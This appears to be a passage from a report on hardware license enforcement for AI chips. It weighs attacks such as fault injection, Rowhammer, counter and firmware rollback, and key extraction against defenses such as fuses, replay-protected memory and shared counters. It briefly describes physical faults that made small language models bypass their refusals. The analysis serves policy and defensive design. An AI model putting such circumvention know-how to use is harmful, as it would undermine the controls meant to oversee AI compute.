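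An authorizer that kept every nonce would notice so many repeats. In Petrie's example of a million chips over five years, the list would take up about 58 terabytes, which is easily affordable. The authorizer couldn't use the list to catch an owner who could make each block return to one particular value, because it would see that value only once. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and including some blocks that use a stored counter instead of randomness.

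### How much carries over to AI accelerators

Two papers from 2026 bring attacks of this general kind closer to AI hardware. *GPUBreach* describes how to gain extra privileges on a GPU using Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory so intensively that nearby bits flip. Rowhammer affects rewritable working memory, so a license meter stored there could be at risk, but it doesn't reset fuses. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used physical faults to make small language models on Nvidia's Jetson computers answer requests they would normally refuse. Jetson computers are made for robots and similar devices, and the attack didn't interfere with their start-up checks.

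The H100 and similar accelerators have their main memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. This design wouldn't protect a license record in a separate flash chip on the circuit board. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, says that a "CEC device" checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start. Microchip sells a family of security controllers that is also called CEC. If the device is a separate part, an owner could interfere with it without opening the GPU.

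An attack on a phone also has to work only once, for long enough to unlock it, whereas an altered AI chip has to run at full load for weeks alongside thousands of others. An alteration that makes the chip crash once a day would greatly reduce its value for training.

The lack of published attacks on data center GPUs is weak evidence that they are secure. A researcher can cheaply buy several old phones and ruin most of them while developing an attack, but an H100 costs about $30,000. A state could afford to destroy a hundred H100s this way and would have no reason to publish the results.

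### Defenses and what they cost

**A write-once counter** is the most direct defense because a burned fuse can't be restored, but the chip also has to burn and read its fuses correctly. Petrie notes that antifuses need a high-voltage supply, which an attacker might disable, so the chip should confirm that the new bit has changed before it starts work. An attacker can also interfere with reading. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, announced the winners of a contest to break its RP2350 microcontroller. One winner, Aedan Cullen, made the chip misread its write-once memory at start-up, which restored functions that the fuses were meant to disable permanently.

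A second option is rewritable memory with an authenticated write counter. Many phones have a small area of this kind, called a replay-protected memory block. The processor and the memory chip share a secret key. Every write must carry a code made with that key and the current write count, so the memory chip rejects a replayed old write. When the processor reads the record, it sends a nonce to check that the reply is fresh. The standard counter allows about 4.3 billion writes, and the flash would wear out long before that.

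With this kind of memory, a chip with numbered licenses could keep its balance through a power cut. If it saved the balance every ten minutes, the owner would lose at most ten minutes. However, this requires a secret key on the chip. An owner who extracted the key, as Jacob and colleagues did with AMD's, could repeatedly restore the full balance and use one license forever, even if a fuse had recorded its use.

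Some counters are slow and wear out. In 2017, Sinisa Matetic and colleagues at ETH Zurich and other institutions measured the counters that Intel then supplied for enclaves. An update took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and one counter failed after about a million writes. A chip that saved its balance every minute would wear out such a counter in about two years, but if it saved every ten minutes, the counter would outlast the chip.

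Their own system, ROTE, **shares the counter among several machines**. Each machine keeps the latest number, and a machine that restarts gets it from the others. Updates took only a millisecond or two on a local network and did not wear out flash memory. To roll the counter back, an attacker would have to reset all the machines at once. This is a good defense when the machines have different owners, but the owner of a licensed data center can switch off every machine in the building at once.

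Nimble, a 2023 design by Sebastian Angel and colleagues, runs a similar service in a cloud. It handled tens of thousands of requests a second with delays under 3.2 milliseconds when it kept its data in memory, and several thousand a second with delays of about 30 milliseconds when it used ordinary cloud storage. A million chips that each saved their balance once a minute would send about 17,000 requests a second, so the in-memory version could probably handle that load. For AI chips, the authorizer or another independent party would have to run the service, and the chips would need a connection to it.

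With such a connection, the chip could instead keep no record and ask for fresh approval at every start, as in the challenge-response designs.

| Defense | Time for one update | What runs out | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once counter | Milliseconds or less | One bit per update | The chip burns and reads its bits correctly |
| Intel's former enclave counters | 80 to 250 milliseconds | About a million writes | Intel's security processor |
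| Memory with a write counter | Usually milliseconds | The flash, eventually | A secret key in two chips |
| ROTE | 1 to 2 milliseconds locally | Nothing | The owner can't reset every machine |
| Nimble | Under 3.2 to about 30 milliseconds | Nothing | Protected programs on independent machines |
| Fresh approval | Under a second online, days by courier | Nothing | The random number generator and the authorizer |

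### Firmware that never moves forward

To prevent firmware rollback, a chip stores a minimum version number in write-once memory and rejects anything older. Suppose the minimum is 5 and the manufacturer has released versions 5, 6 and 7. It then learns that a flaw in version 6 lets an owner skip the license check, so it fixes the flaw in version 8 and tells owners to raise the minimum to 8. If an owner ignores this, the chip will run version 6 for as long as it lasts, because version 6 has a genuine signature and is above the chip's minimum of 5.

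Petrie recognizes this problem. The firmware paper recommends testing every release thoroughly, raising the minimum at the factory, and having each chip sign a statement of its current minimum so that an authorizer can check it.

An authorizer could refuse licenses to chips that haven't advanced, but a chip running the flawed version no longer needs a license. The authorizer would do better to put a minimum firmware version in every license and have the chip burn that number into its fuses before starting. Chips in regular use would then advance without their owners' cooperation, provided the authorizer raised the minimum before anyone found the flaw. Chips in a warehouse would stay behind and might become more valuable to smugglers as researchers discovered more flaws in old firmware.

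In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency. Weeks later, it accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The company later sold a revised card that required newer software. A similar mistake with license firmware could let every chip that hadn't yet advanced past the bad release run without a valid license.

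A signed statement of the firmware version may not be reliable either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attacker runs code on any firmware version the processor will accept, including outdated ones, and extracts the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys. AMD ties those keys to the firmware version to prevent a processor with old firmware from passing for an updated one, but an attacker who has the secret can make it do so.

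A version counter cannot fix a flaw in the permanent start-up program. Jacob and colleagues point out that AMD's first two generations of Ryzen processors have such a flaw, which makes them easier to attack than the newer processors in their experiments. Chips made before the manufacturer corrected such a flaw would always have it.

### One chip or ten thousand

Training a leading AI model requires many thousands of chips, so an attack that takes a month in a laboratory to unlock one chip is nearly useless. Petrie therefore cares most about attacks that are cheap to repeat, and aims to protect against unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent in the embedded-block paper is a secret, non-state project with a budget of $1 billion. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks. A smuggler who could buy unrestricted chips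 for $30,000 each would have no reason to spend $100,000 to unlock one.

The argument for using thousands of blocks is strongest when the attack is physical editing of the circuit. Petrie notes that the features of modern AI chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. Even a very skilled attacker would struggle to make so many edits. If each edit succeeded 99.9 percent of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 edits. With a success rate of 99.99 percent per edit, 37 percent would survive.

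Fault attacks are different because a failed attempt may do no harm, and a block that accepts a false license keeps its allowance until the chip uses it up or loses power. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred works and each takes a second. An attacker who has to attack the blocks one at a time needs about a million attempts, or 12 days, for a single chip. If each block's allowance lasts at most seven days, the chip will spend more time under attack than working.

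But if one disturbance of the power supply could affect every block at once, with the same 1 percent chance for each, an attacker would probably unlock the whole chip in under 20 minutes. Having thousands of blocks adds to the attacker's work only if each must be attacked separately. Petrie proposes randomizing the timing of the checks so that no single disturbance affects them all, and adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when they detect a fault. Nobody has built a chip to test these defenses.

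The blocks are also copies of the same circuit in different places, so a design error would be in every block on every chip. If an attacker found a calculation that avoided the blocks, or a message that confused the license check, the method might spread to 10,000 chips as ordinary software. Mixing several kinds of block and auditing the layout, as mentioned earlier, would reduce this risk. Theft of the authorizer's signing key is a separate risk, and adding blocks that accept the same key does not reduce it.

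Ansari also argues that embedded blocks are physically exposed because they are spread across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary enclosing them all. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to harden, but it leaves an attacker with only one target. Ansari considers existing performance counters the weakest choice against a determined owner, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

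Ansari argues that defenses against states should have the more modest goal of making tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. If an owner had altered 1 percent of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the alteration left visible traces. A state that wanted to free a useful number of chips from their licenses would have to alter far more than 1 percent, which would make detection more likely. Smuggled chips are never inspected, so their only protection is the cost of the attack.
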